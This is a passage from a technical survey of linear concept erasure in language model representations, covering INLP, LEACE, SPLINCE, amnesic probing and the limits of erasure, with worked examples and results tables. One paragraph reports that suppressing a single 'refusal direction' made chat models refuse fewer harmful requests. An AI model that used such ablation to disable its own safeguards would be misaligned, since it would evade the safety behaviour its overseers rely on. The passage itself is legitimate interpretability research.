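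Sentiment directions from template prompts transferred best to real reviews at layers near the middle of the network. Early layers are less suitable partly because they mostly reflect words in isolation. Tigges and colleagues found that "doubt" in the phrase "Don't doubt it" starts out negative in GPT-2 small and becomes positive several layers later, once the model has taken the negation into account. The sign flipped between layers 1 and 10 in 78% to 100% of 27 such examples, depending on how they estimated the direction.

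The token position also has to be chosen carefully. The model stores sentiment at commas, full stops and nouns such as "movie", as well as on emotional words like "horrible", and later positions use these copies. An edit restricted to emotional words would therefore miss them. Deleting the sentiment direction at every position removed 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy in classifying reviews, while deleting it only at commas removed 36%.

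### The projection

Let $r$ be the estimated direction, scaled to length 1. The number $r\cdot x$ is the component of the representation $x$ along $r$, and the projection subtracts it:

$$x' = x - r\,(r\cdot x).$$

If $r=(0.6,\,0.8)$ and $x=(5,\,10)$, then $r\cdot x = 3+8 = 11$, and subtracting $11r=(6.6,\,8.8)$ from $x$ gives $x'=(-1.6,\,1.2)$. The new vector has no component along $r$, since $0.6\times(-1.6)+0.8\times1.2=0$. The edit moves the representation a distance of 11.

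Much of that distance may be unnecessary. If the average component over ordinary text is 9, this text is only 2 above average, and the other 9 carries no information about which texts show the concept. A variant of the projection therefore sets the component to its average $m$ instead of zero:

$$x' = x - r\,(r\cdot x - m).$$

With $m=9$, the result is $(3.8,\,8.4)$, a change of length 2. The two versions correspond to zero ablation and mean ablation. They differ by a constant vector, here $(5.4,\,7.2)$, so a linear probe with a bias term can learn exactly as much from either. The later layers are nonlinear, and an average value usually disrupts them less than zero does. The derivation in *LEACE* also shows that putting the mean back minimizes the average squared change for any projection.

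To delete a subspace of $k$ dimensions, a researcher collects $k$ perpendicular unit vectors that span it as the rows of a matrix $W$ and multiplies each representation $x$ by $P = I - W^\top W$. This is an orthogonal projection, so $Px$ is the closest vector to $x$ that has no component in the subspace. The formula only works if the directions are perpendicular, and deleting overlapping directions one at a time can bring back a component that was already removed. For example, deleting $(1,0)$ from $(5,10)$ leaves $(0,10)$, but then deleting $(0.6,0.8)$ leaves $(-4.8,\,3.6)$, which has a component along $(1,0)$ again. *Projective Methods for Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Language Models* includes a softer version that shrinks the component along each gender direction in proportion to how much of the difference between paired sentences that direction explains.

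### The same edit as a change of weights

The projection is linear, so a researcher can apply it to the whole residual stream or to each vector that goes into it. Suppose $r=(0.6,0.8)$ is a sentiment direction and the representation $(5,10)$ was formed as follows.

| Source | Vector added | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| Look-up vector | (2, 1) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Attention head | (1, 4) | (−1.28, 0.96) |
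| MLP | (2, 5) | (−1.12, 0.84) |
| Sum | (5, 10) | (−1.6, 1.2) |

Projecting the three vectors separately gives the same total as projecting their sum. A researcher can therefore build the projection into the stored weights by applying $P$ to the attention head's output matrix, the MLP's output matrix and bias, and each vector in the embedding table. For the head, $W_O$ becomes $PW_O$, since $P(W_O v)=(PW_O)v$ for every $v$. If every source is changed, nothing in the model can write to the sentiment direction, and the residual stream stays free of it at every layer. Later layers will receive different inputs and compute different outputs, but these will be the same whether the projection is applied during the forward pass or built into the weights.

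*Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation* (2023) applies this idea to gender stereotypes. It finds the directions most correlated with gendered outputs and multiplies the output matrices of several successive MLP layers by a projection $P$ that removes them. The edited matrices have the same shape as the originals, so the model needs no extra code and runs at the same speed. However, the edited weights act on every token in every text, whereas an activation edit can be limited to certain tokens, such as commas. Restoring the average component also requires adding a constant vector, which multiplication by $P$ cannot do.

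### Iterative nullspace projection

After one projection, a new probe can often still find the concept along some other direction. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, deal with this by repetition. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), is a loop:

1. Train a linear classifier, with weight matrix $W_i$, to predict the concept from the current representations.
2. Compute the projection onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors $x$ for which $W_i x = 0$.
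3. Apply the projection to all the representations.
4. Repeat until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label.

Each classifier learns from data that no longer contain the earlier classifiers' directions, so its weights are perpendicular to theirs. The product of all the projections is therefore also an orthogonal projection. For a concept with two values, each round removes one dimension.

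Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on gender in GloVe word vectors. They labelled words as male or female according to their position along the line from "she" to "he". Before INLP, a linear classifier separated the two groups perfectly. After 35 rounds of INLP, its accuracy was 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%, because INLP only removes information that linear classifiers can use. Learning the directions from data also worked better than choosing them by hand. Ten rounds of INLP lowered linear accuracy to 54.4%, whereas removing ten directions defined by the differences between pairs such as "girl" and "boy" lowered it only to 80.7%.

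*Null It Out* also uses iterative nullspace projection (INLP) to stop a classifier from relying on gender when it predicts a person's profession from a biography. Projecting the directions found by 300 gender classifiers out of BERT representations, then retraining the final layer, reduced the typical gap between men and women in the rate of correct predictions from 0.184 to 0.095. Overall accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

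From results like these, Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of dimensions. The two-coordinate example shows why the number of INLP rounds is a poor measure of how many dimensions a concept occupies. The first round deletes the probe's direction, $(4,1)$, which leaves the class means 1.46 apart. A second probe detects this gap, and the second round deletes the only remaining dimension. Deleting the difference of means instead would have hidden the concept from linear probes in one step and kept the other dimension.

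### Erasure as a game

Ravfogel and colleagues avoid this waste in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* by choosing the projection and the predictor against each other. The predictor $\theta$ is adjusted to lower the prediction loss $\ell$, and the projection $P$, which may delete at most $k$ dimensions, is adjusted to raise it:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{P}\;\sum_{n}\ell\big(y_n,\; g^{-1}(\theta^\top P x_n)\big).$$

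Here $y_n$ is the label of representation $x_n$, and $g^{-1}$ turns a score into a prediction, such as a probability. A problem of this form is called a minimax game. INLP repeatedly finds the best $\theta$ for the current data and deletes it, but a different deletion might raise the next predictor's loss more. The paper advises using the smallest $k$ that maximizes the loss.

With squared-error loss, deleting the single direction $X^\top y$, the covariance between the representations and the label, solves the game exactly. No linear predictor can then do better than guessing the average label. The first step of INLP deletes the regression weights instead, so INLP may need to remove more dimensions to achieve the same result. The two methods agree if each round of INLP picks the direction with the highest covariance with the label.

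Classification has no such formula, partly because the set of allowed projections is hard to search. An average of two projections is usually not a projection, so small steps lead out of the set. The paper's algorithm, relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure (R-LACE), enlarges the set to include all such averages. It alternates gradient steps on $\theta$ and $P$, and after each step moves $P$ to the nearest point in the enlarged set. The paper uses R-LACE to remove gender from PCA-compressed GloVe vectors by projecting out one dimension.

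*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) skips the optimisation and projects out the direction between the class means. On the gender task, one such projection hid the concept from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and it changed the nearest neighbours of random words less. This suggests that many of the dimensions INLP deletes have little to do with the concept. However, INLP scored better on one test of biased word associations, and class means are sensitive to outliers.

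### Amnesic probing

Deleting a property by projection is one way to test whether a model uses it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to delete grammatical properties from BERT's representation just before the word-prediction layer, then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word.

Any large edit can harm a model, so two controls test whether the damage comes from losing the property itself. The first deletes random directions, as many as the original edit removed. The second restores the deleted property by adding 32 numbers that encode the correct label, then retrains the output layer. If that restores performance, the loss of the property is enough to explain the damage.

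With the words visible in its input, BERT normally predicted 94.1% of them correctly. Deleting coarse part of speech (noun, verb and so on) lowered this to 61.9%, compared with 89.7% after deleting random directions, and returning the labels restored it. Deleting the information about where phrases begin changed almost nothing, although a probe could read it with 85% accuracy. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found essentially no correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from deletion. A property that a probe can read may therefore go unused, at least at the layer tested.

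The results for properties with many classes are much weaker. To remove 41 types of grammatical dependency, INLP deleted 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional representations, which left almost nothing to compare with a random control. BERT's word-prediction accuracy fell to 7.1% with INLP and 12.3% when random directions were deleted instead. When Elazar and colleagues repeated the experiment with the words hidden, as in BERT's training, accuracy was 4.67% in both cases.

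In *LEACE*'s replication, a classifier could still predict part of speech better than the majority baseline after 20 rounds of INLP had deleted 360 dimensions. The least-change formula that the paper proposes needed to delete only 17 for the same 18 tags. The two methods also led to different conclusions about where BERT uses part of speech, since INLP did the most damage at layer 6 and the least-change formula did the most at layer 11.

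Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the full procedure, including the controls, in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. The table shows BERT's word-prediction accuracy, which was 94.12% before any edit. Each "Random" row shows the accuracy after deleting as many random directions as the method in the row above deleted.

| Edit | Dependency labels | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
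|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.74 | 14.60 | 72.95 |
| Random | 4.67 | 4.86 | 90.21 |
| Mean projection | 79.49 | 65.39 | 86.87 |
| Random | 93.98 | 93.85 | 94.05 |
| LEACE | 86.82 | 70.96 | 90.18 |
| Random | 93.71 | 94.01 | 93.95 |

For two of the three properties, deleting random directions did more damage than INLP, so the INLP result is not evidence that BERT uses those properties. For fine part of speech, this contradicts the original study, where random deletion left 56.5% accuracy. The difference is probably because the new run needed 765 projections instead of 585. Mean projection and LEACE delete at most 45 directions. Deleting that many random directions does almost no damage, and the effect of removing the property is clear. This effect is concentrated in function words. Both methods lowered accuracy on determiners by 68 percentage points and did not affect accuracy on verbs.

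An amnesic experiment can show that BERT relies on a property, but its estimate of how much can be off by a factor of two. Mean projection and LEACE both left probe accuracy for dependency labels at 14.3%, but mean projection lowered word prediction by 14.6 points and LEACE by 7.3.

### Concepts that occur together

A more basic objection is that INLP assumes a gender probe finds the gender direction. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can also give weight to an unrelated feature, even when gender alone would be enough to classify every example correctly.

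This happens because many such classifiers are trained to maximise the margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example. Suppose each person has a profession value and a gender value, in that order, and the training data are $(1,1)$ and $(-1,3)$ for men and $(-1,-1)$ and $(1,-3)$ for women. The sign of the second number gives the gender, with a margin of 1. A probe along $(1,1)$ also classifies everyone correctly, but training selects it because its margin is 1.41. Its margin is larger because profession agrees with gender for the two people closest to the gender-only boundary.

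INLP then deletes the direction $(1,1)$, which moves a man at $(1,3)$ to $(-1,1)$ and a woman at $(1,-3)$ to $(2,-2)$. Both had a profession value of $1$ before the edit, but now his is $-1$ and hers is $2$. A classifier that used only profession, and was therefore fair, now treats them differently because of their gender. Kumar and colleagues prove that later rounds can't undo this damage and that enough rounds can delete everything.

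To test this, they trained classifiers on data in which the concept never varied, so the classifiers had no reason to use it and INLP should have made no difference. But in a synthetic task, accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and it fell faster when the concept and the task were more strongly correlated. The same happened to a classifier that decides whether one sentence contradicts another when INLP removed information about whether words like "never" were present, unless those words were uncorrelated with contradiction in the data. Stopping INLP early could leave a classifier more dependent on the concept than it was at the start, as happened in one run by the time accuracy first dropped, after about seven rounds.

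Amnesic probing would lead us to conclude, wrongly, that all these classifiers used the concept. The random control would not reveal the mistake, because removing random directions rarely affects the features that the task needs. Giving the model back the correct concept labels is a better check, but it can also mislead, since labels that correlate with the task help the model recover even if it never used the concept.

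Kumar and colleagues expect every method based on probes to have this problem. Taking the difference between class means avoids the form of it caused by margins. In the example above, the average man is at $(0,2)$ and the average woman at $(0,-2)$, so the difference points along gender alone. However, if most of the men in the data had one profession and most of the women another, the means would differ in profession too. No estimate can separate two concepts that always occur together, so the remedy is better data, such as sentences that differ only in the target concept. Ravfogel and colleagues describe a version of INLP that trains each round's classifier on people from a single profession, so that it can't use profession to predict gender.

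### One direction or several

Some concepts need more than one dimension because they have more than two values. The average representations of 18 parts of speech, for example, can differ along 17 independent directions, and hiding part of speech from linear probes means deleting all of them. Deleting one direction is enough to hide a two-valued concept from linear probes, but only experiments can show whether one direction is enough to control a behaviour.

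Most of the model's above-chance accuracy on sentiment depends on one direction, though deleting that direction everywhere still left about a quarter of that accuracy. When Tigges and colleagues used DAS to train a single direction, the model's verdict flipped on 53.5% of real reviews, leaving nearly half unchanged. Training two directions at once lowered the share to 49.0%, and training three lowered it to 39.4%, apparently because the extra dimensions fitted quirks of the template.

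The best-known dispute is about refusal. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction largely governed whether chat models refused a request. Suppressing it made models refuse fewer harmful requests, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues argue in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) that this account is incomplete. They estimated a direction for each of 11 sets of prompts. Some sets were about safety, while others contained requests that the model couldn't fulfill, that left out necessary information, or that only sounded dangerous. Cosine similarities between the directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular.

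The different directions nevertheless had similar effects when added to the representation. In Gemma 2 9B, each raised the refusal rate from 50% to above 90% on both harmful and harmless prompts. This similarity is partly a ceiling effect, since models that refuse nearly everything are hard to tell apart, although Joad and colleagues report the same trade-off at lower strengths. One exception was the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen 7B, which left both rates at about 50%. The wording of the refusals also varied, with some directions leading to statements about not being human and others to brief expressions of confusion or warnings about the law.

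Deletion separated the categories more clearly than addition did. After Joad and colleagues deleted the safety direction, the models still refused about 30% to 50% of the prompts in the non-safety categories. Geometry may explain the difference. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, a long step along one also moves the representation half that distance along the other, but deleting one leaves the other with 87% of its length.

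An analysis with sparse autoencoders found a small core of features that were active across many kinds of refusal, and a larger number that were specific to one topic or style. Each of the 11 directions would then be a different mixture of shared and specific features. On this reading, one direction can easily shift the rate of refusal, as the 2024 study found, but the model's representation of refusal has more than one part. Joad and colleagues mention two other studies that also found more than one direction. One of those studies separated recognising harm from carrying out the refusal.

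Joad and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and estimated each direction from as few as 32 prompts of each kind. Samples that small make the estimated directions look less alike than they are. Where they had enough prompts, they re-estimated the directions from separate samples to check their stability. They make no claim about much larger models, in which the kinds of refusal could be more separate.

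## Erasing a concept with the smallest change

Projecting out the difference of class means prevents linear probes from detecting a two-valued concept, but it usually changes the representations more than necessary. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) achieves the same result with the smallest average change. Belrose and colleagues derived the formula after working out the exact conditions under which a linear probe cannot detect a concept.

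### Linear guardedness

When Ravfogel and colleagues introduced INLP, they called representations linearly guarded if no linear classifier could predict the concept more accurately than always guessing the most common label. *LEACE* defines the condition by loss instead of accuracy. Let $X$ be the representation of a random text and $Z$ its label. A linear predictor computes $b + AX$, and a loss $\mathcal{L}$ scores the result against $Z$. With $A = 0$, the prediction is the same for every text, though it can still reflect how common each label is. $X$ linearly guards $Z$ if, for every loss that is convex in the prediction, no choice of $A$ and $b$ has a lower expected loss than the best of these constant predictors. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training probes, and squared error are both convex.

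Belrose and colleagues prove that $X$ linearly guards $Z$ exactly when every class has the same mean representation. One direction of the proof needs only Jensen's inequality, by which the average value of a convex function is at least its value at the average input. Within the class $z$, this gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(b + AX,\, z)\,\big|\,Z=z\big] \;\ge\; \mathcal{L}\big(b + A\,\mathbb{E}[X\mid Z=z],\; z\big).$$

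A linear probe therefore does no better on the real data than it would if every representation equaled its class mean. If all the classes share one mean $\mu$, the probe would in that case predict the constant $b + A\mu$ for every text. So every linear probe has at least the loss of some constant predictor.

The other direction follows from the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the weights, taken at the best constant predictor. For each class, this derivative is proportional to the difference between the mean of that class and the mean of all other texts. If the two means differ, a small change to the weights lowers the loss, so the constant predictor was not the best linear predictor.

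The condition also has a form that is easier to use when designing an edit. If $Z_j$ is 1 for texts in class $j$ and 0 for the rest, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_i, Z_j) = P(Z=j)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[X_i\mid Z=j]-\mathbb{E}[X_i]\big),$$

so equal class means amount to zero covariance between the representation and the label. An edit $x \mapsto Px + b$ turns the covariance matrix $\Sigma_{XZ}$ into $P\Sigma_{XZ}$. It therefore hides the concept from linear probes if and only if $P\Sigma_{XZ} = 0$.

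The guarantee covers only what a linear probe can learn by minimising a convex loss. Accuracy is not a convex loss, so some linear rules can still predict the concept after erasure. Suppose that on some coordinate, 90% of the texts with the concept have the value 1 and the other 10% have −9, while 90% of the texts without it have −1 and the other 10% have 9. Both groups have a mean of 0, so a probe trained with cross-entropy will learn a weight of zero. Yet classifying the texts by the sign of the coordinate labels 90% of them correctly, though real data may seldom be this lopsided.

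### Whiten, project, unwhiten

Many matrices satisfy $P\Sigma_{XZ}=0$, including the zero matrix. LEACE is the one that minimises the mean squared change $\mathbb{E}\|r(X)-X\|^2$:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P_{W\Sigma_{XZ}} W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X]), \qquad W = (\Sigma_{XX}^{1/2})^{+}.$$

Here $\Sigma_{XX}$ is the covariance matrix of the representations, and $^{+}$ denotes the pseudoinverse, which is the ordinary inverse when one exists. Multiplying by $W$ whitens the data, making the coordinates uncorrelated, each with variance 1. $P_{W\Sigma_{XZ}}$ is the orthogonal projection onto the whitened directions that covary with the concept. LEACE finds the part of the whitened representation in those directions, converts it back to the original coordinates and subtracts it.

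Whitening is what makes the change as small as possible. Take a single coordinate $X_i$ and look for the closest linear combination of coordinates that does not covary with the concept. We can write $X_i$ as a weighted sum of whitened coordinates, choosing the axes so that the first few span the concept's directions. Whitened coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so the mean squared change from altering the weights is simply the sum of the squared alterations. The constraint forces the weights on the first few axes to zero, and altering any other weight only adds to the total. The same argument applies to every coordinate separately, so LEACE remains optimal however one weights the coordinates against each other. (Measures of edit size that are not squared distances can still rank edits differently.)

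Suppose representations have two coordinates, mean zero and covariance

$$\Sigma_{XX} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

and that the texts with and without the concept are equally common and have means $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$. The representation $(4,1)$ goes through three steps:

1. Whitening turns $(4,1)$ into $(2.21,\,-0.32)$, and turns the concept's direction $(1,0)$ into $(0.63,\,-0.32)$.
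2. Projecting out the whitened direction leaves $(0.32,\,0.63)$.
3. Unwhitening gives $(1,1)$.

An orthogonal projection would set the first coordinate to zero and give $(0,1)$. Its mean squared change is the variance of the first coordinate, which is 4. LEACE uses the positive correlation between the two coordinates. The second coordinate does not covary with the concept, and the best linear guess of the first coordinate from the second is the second coordinate's own value. LEACE therefore replaces the first coordinate with a copy of the second, for a mean squared change of $4 + 2 - 2\times 2 = 2$.

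Mathematicians call a projection like this oblique, because it moves points at a slant to the line on which they end up. Guardedness only fixes which directions the projection sends to zero, so we can choose the subspace where the results land. Earlier methods used orthogonal projections because these send each point to the nearest point of a given subspace, but a different subspace can be closer to the data. In the example, the orthogonal projection puts every point on the vertical axis, and LEACE puts every point on the diagonal, which is closer to most of the data. The unusual point $(0,4)$ is an exception, since LEACE moves it to $(4,4)$ while the orthogonal projection leaves it where it is.

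For a two-valued concept with a difference of class means $m$, the formula for centred data reduces to

$$r(x) = x - m\,\frac{m^\top \Sigma_{XX}^{-1} x}{m^\top \Sigma_{XX}^{-1} m}.$$

The vector $\Sigma_{XX}^{-1}m$ points in the same direction as the least-squares probe's weights. LEACE therefore measures the strength of the concept with the probe's weights and subtracts it along the difference of means, whereas an orthogonal projection uses the difference of means for both steps. In the example, the probe computes $x_1 - x_2$, which is 3 at $(4,1)$, so LEACE subtracts $(3,0)$.

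If each text's label is available when the model runs, the edit can be even smaller. A variant called Oracle LEACE subtracts the difference between the text's class mean and the overall mean.

| Edit | $(4,1)$ becomes | Mean squared change | Needs labels when the model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal projection | $(0,1)$ | 4 | No |
| LEACE | $(1,1)$ | 2 | No |
| Oracle LEACE | $(3,1)$, if the text has the concept | 1 | Yes |

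*Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) introduces spectral attribute removal (SAL), the main alternative that uses an orthogonal projection. SAL uses a singular value decomposition of $\Sigma_{XZ}$ to rank directions by how strongly they covary with the label, then projects out the first $k$. If $k$ equals the rank of $\Sigma_{XZ}$, the condition $P\Sigma_{XZ}=0$ holds and SAL also guarantees linear guardedness. With this choice of $k$, SAL on a two-valued concept is the same as projecting out the difference of class means.

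Shao and colleagues tested SAL on the GloVe gender task. A linear classifier still predicted gender perfectly after they removed one direction, but its accuracy fell to 50.2% after they removed two. By the theorem, removing one direction should be enough when the data are centred, so the first direction probably captured the average word vector instead of gender. Scores on standard tests of word similarity stayed the same or rose by up to 0.02.

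### Scrubbing a concept from every layer

After a concept is erased at one layer, later layers can compute it again from the remaining information. *LEACE* therefore introduces concept scrubbing, which applies an eraser at every layer. It fits an eraser at the first layer, applies it, runs the edited representations through to the next layer and fits the next eraser there. Fitting all the erasers on the unedited model would not work, because each edit changes the inputs to later layers. INLP deletes so many dimensions that applying it at every layer would turn the model's output into gibberish.

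Belrose and colleagues scrubbed part of speech from seven language models. They fitted the erasers on about four million tokens and tested them on about four million more. The table gives the loss in bits per byte of text, where higher is worse. The random control deletes the same number of directions at each layer, chosen at random, and the unigram baseline predicts each token from its overall frequency alone.

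| | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Random | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.84 | 1.96 | 2.79 | 2.25 | 3.57 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.26 | 3.16 | 3.53 | 3.44 | 4.17 | 4.69 |
| Unigram | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

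LEACE and SAL both hide part of speech from the same class of probes, but SAL raises the loss of LLaMA 7B by 2.55 bits, while LEACE raises it by 1.04. Belrose and colleagues attribute the difference to SAL damaging useful features. They point out that using SAL alone would have led researchers to overestimate how much the models rely on part of speech.

The same doubt applies to the LEACE figures. After scrubbing with LEACE, three of the four Pythia models predict text worse than the unigram baseline, and after SAL all seven models do. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information could still use word meanings, the topic and the preceding words, so it should easily beat a predictor that ignores context. A loss above the baseline means the later layers turned unfamiliar inputs into confident wrong predictions, much like the spoofing that Li and Janson describe for ablation. The increase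 for Pythia 6.9B, from 0.64 to 3.57, therefore doesn't measure how much that model uses part of speech. The LLaMA figures stay below the baseline, but they may include some of the same damage.

The random control matches the number of directions removed but not the size of the change. Fewer than 20 random directions out of LLaMA 7B's 4,096 account for under 0.5% of the variance on average, and the directions that separate nouns from verbs may account for much more. So the models depend on something in the part-of-speech directions, but how much of this is due to part of speech itself remains unknown.

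An oblique projection can lengthen a vector, as with $(0,4)$ above, and when such projections were repeated at certain layers of some models, the representations grew until the calculation failed. This never happened with SAL, because an orthogonal projection cannot lengthen a vector. Belrose and colleagues solved the problem by using a weighted average of the LEACE and SAL matrices whenever LEACE alone would increase the total variance. The average still guards the concept, because both matrices send $\Sigma_{XZ}$ to zero and so any weighted average of them does too.

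### Damage to correlated concepts

*LEACE* also repeats the test in which a classifier predicts people's professions from BERT representations of their biographies. Erasing gender lowered accuracy only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between men and women in the rate of correct predictions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When Belrose and colleagues refitted the classifier on the edited representations, accuracy rose by 0.8 points, but the gap grew back to 0.158. Refitting undid about two thirds of the improvement in the gap, even though no linear probe trained in the usual way could detect gender in the data.

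Part of the explanation may be that guardedness concerns the average over all men and all women and says nothing about men and women within one profession. Suppose a representation has a profession coordinate, 0.5 for nurses and −0.5 for surgeons, and a gender coordinate, 1 for women and −1 for men. There are as many women as men, and 80% of the women but only 20% of the men are nurses. The average woman is then at $(0.3, 1)$ and the average man at $(-0.3,-1)$. LEACE subtracts $(0.3,1)$ from every woman and adds it to every man, which gives these values on the profession coordinate:

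| | Before | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Male nurse | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Female surgeon | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| Male surgeon | −0.5 | −0.2 |

The averages for women and men are now both zero, as guardedness requires. But a classifier that uses only profession scores female nurses lower than male ones, the same kind of unfairness that INLP caused in Kumar and colleagues' example. No eraser that guarantees guardedness can avoid this here. If men and women in the same profession kept the same average and the professions remained distinguishable, the overall averages for women and men would differ, because a larger share of the women than of the men are nurses.

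Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, try to limit the damage with a method now known as SPLINCE. (They called it SPLICE at first, and *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) uses the newer name.) It adds a second constraint to the LEACE problem. If $Y$ is a label worth keeping, such as profession, SPLINCE minimises the mean squared change subject to

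$$P\Sigma_{XZ} = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad P\Sigma_{XY} = \Sigma_{XY}.$$

In the nurse example, LEACE lowers the covariance between the profession coordinate and the profession from 0.25 to 0.16. SPLINCE restores it to 0.25 by stretching the edited coordinate by a factor of 1.56. This moves the female nurse from 0.2 to 0.31 and the male nurse from 0.8 to 1.25, so the gap between them stays the same relative to the coordinate's scale.

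This agrees with a theorem that Holstege and colleagues prove about all such methods. SAL, LEACE and SPLINCE delete the same directions and differ only in where they map what remains, so an invertible linear map converts the output of one into that of another. A linear classifier refitted without regularisation can absorb that map into its weights, so it makes the same predictions after any of the three. The choice between them matters when the refitting penalises large weights, or when the later weights stay fixed, as they do when someone edits a running language model.

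Holstege and colleagues tested the case of fixed weights by editing the last layer of three Llama models and giving them prompts such as "the plumber wanted that". They estimated how much the odds of "he" over "she" depended on a profession's gender stereotype and on factual gender, which distinguishes "waiter" from "waitress". Each figure is the factor by which the odds change when the stereotype or factual score rises by one unit, so a value of 1 means no influence.

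| | Llama 2 7B: stereotype | Fact | Llama 2 13B: stereotype | Fact | Llama 3 8B: stereotype | Fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3.59 | 15.71 | 3.84 | 20.20 | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| SAL | 0.80 | 5.90 | 0.84 | 4.81 | 0.87 | 3.50 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 | 0.88 | 16.32 | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| SPLINCE | 0.79 | 24.27 | 0.81 | 33.24 | 0.82 | 13.43 |

All three methods remove most of the influence of stereotypes and slightly reverse it. SAL damages the influence of factual gender most. SPLINCE keeps more of that influence than LEACE does, but in both Llama 2 models it raises it more than 50% above its original level. If the aim is to change only the influence of stereotypes, this increase is also an error, and for Llama 2 7B it is larger than LEACE's. Preserving the covariance with a label evidently does not preserve how the model uses the label.

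With SPLINCE, the user must also choose in advance which label to protect, and protecting it requires a larger change to the representations. Holstege and colleagues report that the method sometimes fails in middle layers and that they have no theory of when it should outperform LEACE.

### Leaks through a classifier's decisions

A linear probe is also a poor proxy for the rest of the model, even when only one layer remains. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) shows that when gender is linearly guarded in the last hidden layer, a classifier on top of that layer may still reveal gender, depending on how many classes it chooses between. Several studies had assumed that no such classifier could reveal gender.

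To measure leakage, researchers fix a family of predictors, such as all linear probes, and compute how far the family's lowest cross-entropy falls when the predictors can see the representation. If the family contains every possible predictor, this drop is ordinary mutual information, and further processing of the representation can never increase it. But when the family is limited, further processing can make information accessible to predictors that could not use it before.

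If the classifier has two classes, such as positive and negative sentiment, its decisions reveal no more about the concept than a linear probe could learn from the representation. The proof assumes probes whose output takes only two probability values. The result fails with four classes. For example, biographies could form four clusters, one in each quadrant of a plane, with women in the upper right and lower left and men in the other two. Both group means lie at the centre, so gender is guarded. But a linear classifier with four classes can learn to predict the quadrant, which determines gender exactly. A linear probe can't recover gender from the classifier's four scores, because they are linear in the representation, but picking the highest score is a nonlinear step that can reveal it.

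Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a classifier of this kind exists whenever the concept is constant within each region of such a partition, though ordinary training may not find it. Still, a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so erasing a concept from its last layer does not guarantee that its choice of words won't reveal the concept. The same limit applies to the classifier in the profession test, which also has many classes.

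### What perfect erasure must cost

One response is to demand more, and require that no predictor of any kind can recover the concept. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) works out how much of the original information can survive. Let $X'$ be the edited representation. Perfect erasure means $I(X';Z)=0$, and it implies

$$I(X';X) = I(X';X\mid Z) \le H(X\mid Z).$$

The information that $X'$ carries about $X$ consists of information about the concept, which is zero if erasure is complete, and information about what distinguishes representations with the same concept value. The second part cannot exceed $H(X\mid Z)$, the uncertainty about $X$ that remains once $Z$ is known. If $X'$ keeps $u$ bits of information about $X$, at least $u - H(X\mid Z)$ of them are therefore about the concept.

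Suppose $X$ takes four equally likely values, $x_1$ and $x_2$ for women and $x_3$ and $x_4$ for men. $X$ then carries 2 bits, and perfect erasure can keep at most 1. Mapping $x_1$ and $x_3$ to one point and $x_2$ and $x_4$ to another keeps that 1 bit. This construction works whenever the two groups have the same list of probabilities, because each member of one group then has a partner in the other. When the lists differ, perfect erasure is still possible but loses more information, and finding the best pairing is computationally hard.

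For a balanced two-valued concept, the bound puts the unavoidable loss at one bit, but it doesn't measure whether a model can use the information that remains. If all the representations in each group are equally likely, any pairing between the groups reaches the bound, including one that matches a nurse's biography with a random surgeon's. A new network trained on the edited representations could learn to use them, but the later layers of an existing language model would produce nonsense. The theory also assumes that the set of possible representations is finite and that each one occurs with only one value of the concept.

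In the paper's experiments, its method reached the bound on synthetic data when the groups matched. In that setting, LEACE and INLP kept most of the original information but leaked the concept, while two nonlinear methods hid the concept but lost most of the other information. On real embeddings, the paper's method has to estimate the probabilities from samples, and it no longer has a guarantee.

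Belrose and colleagues suspect that no general solution exists. Information about a concept could in principle be encrypted, and an eraser would have to find it before removing it without other damage. Kernel methods, which apply linear erasure after a fixed nonlinear transformation, show a smaller version of this difficulty. Shao and colleagues developed one from SAL, but according to *LEACE*, erasers fitted with one transformation protect poorly against probes that use another.

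### Erasing against nonlinear probes

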